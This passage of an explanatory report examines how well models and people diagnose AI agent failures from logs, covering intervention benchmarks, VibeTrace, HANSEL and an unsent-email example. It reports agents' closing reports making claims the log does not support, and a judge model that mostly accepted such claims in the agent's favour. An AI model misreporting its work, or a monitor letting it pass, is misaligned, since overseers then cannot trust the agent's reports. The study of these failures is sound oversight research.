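This test avoids a weakness in older ones, which check the step a model identifies as the mistake against a label written by a person or another model. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step scores 67% to 96% on these older tests. In their own benchmark, a strong model's score fell by 17.1 points when it was made to change the last step.

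Ordinary users have a harder task, because they don't know whether the agent failed. In a second version of the test, five models were given 87 recorded runs, including some that succeeded. Before each irreversible action, the model had to decide whether to step in, which it could do only once per run, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished failures but the worst at this, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, was one of the two best at deciding when to step in. How well a product explains past failures is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will prevent the next one.

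The simulation also offered unusually favourable conditions for diagnosing errors. It recorded every result in full and could return to any earlier state. A real log may be incomplete, and actions such as sending an email cannot be undone to test a diagnosis. The failed runs came from small models, whose mistakes may be easier to find than a stronger agent's.

Checking an agent's closing report against its log is a simpler task, but a model can be bad at that too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared an automatic judge's verdicts with a person's. The judge erred mostly in the agent's favour, accepting 37 of the 63 claims for which the person had found no support. It was a small model from 2025 working on unusually hard claims, so a newer model should do better on ordinary ones. A model's warnings would be most useful if they pointed to a particular step that the user could check.

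### Logs for debugging and investigation

Logs are much more useful to someone who already knows something went wrong. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes an experienced user of VibeTrace, a tool that displays an agent's log as a diagram. The user had asked an agent to compare two designs for a chat application and present the results as a web page. The user opened the three steps marked with errors and found that a search tool had hit its usage limit, a command had too many arguments, and a tool call was invalid.

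A developer can act on all three findings, for instance by raising the search limit or correcting the tool's instructions. But the software had already marked those steps as errors. It would not mark an estimated youth price as an error, because the agent completed that step without a technical failure.

Training and time also matter. To build the dataset for HANSEL, two researchers labelled 1,177 steps in 96 runs by whether each step was needed to verify the answer. They followed written rules, took about 20 hours (roughly 12 minutes a run), and agreed closely. HANSEL's users had no such rules and spent two or three minutes on an answer. In the programming experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, so the advantage apparently came from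 knowledge of the subject.

An investigator can also start from a specific complaint. If the town clerk never receives the email, a library technician can go straight to the email entry in the agent's log and see that the message was only a draft. The librarian who delegated the task had no reason to open that entry. It would have been more useful to show the librarian the unsent draft beside a button to send it.
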